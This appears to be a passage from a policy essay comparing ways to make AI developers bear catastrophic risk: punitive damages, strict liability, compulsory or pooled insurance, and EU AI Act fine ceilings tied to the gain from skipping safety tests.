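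Other proposals would make developers pay for catastrophic risks in advance. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate. He wants American courts to award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, in smaller cases that could have become such disasters. Suppose an AI agent did €1 million of damage in an incident that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing €3 trillion of harm. The court could add up to €300 million in punitive damages for that risk. Weil concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that this works only if smaller accidents come first.

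By February 2026, Weil's plan also included strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they were careful, and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a notice of his talk at Harvard College (2026). Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think lawsuits should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability acts directly on the risks developers create for others.

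Trout also favours compulsory insurance, but only for catastrophes, and preferably from a single insurer that the main developers own together. This insurer could inspect them all and charge the careless ones more. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has a commercial interest in the idea. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve safety if insurers can observe how careful a company is, but can weaken it otherwise. An insurer would have the same difficulty as the AI Office in judging a developer's tests from outside.

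The EU could also tie the ceiling to the gain from the breach. Its Market Abuse Regulation, which covers insider dealing, already requires member states to allow maximum fines of at least three times the profit, where authorities can determine that profit. If the AI Act set the ceiling at 3 percent of turnover or three times the gain, whichever is higher, a developer that gained €921 million by skipping its tests could be fined up to about €2.8 billion. A fine of that size would, on average, outweigh the gain if the chance of being fined were more than one in three. With the one-in-four chance in the example, the multiple would have to be more than four. The Commission would also have to prove how much the developer gained by releasing its model early, which would be harder than looking up its turnover.
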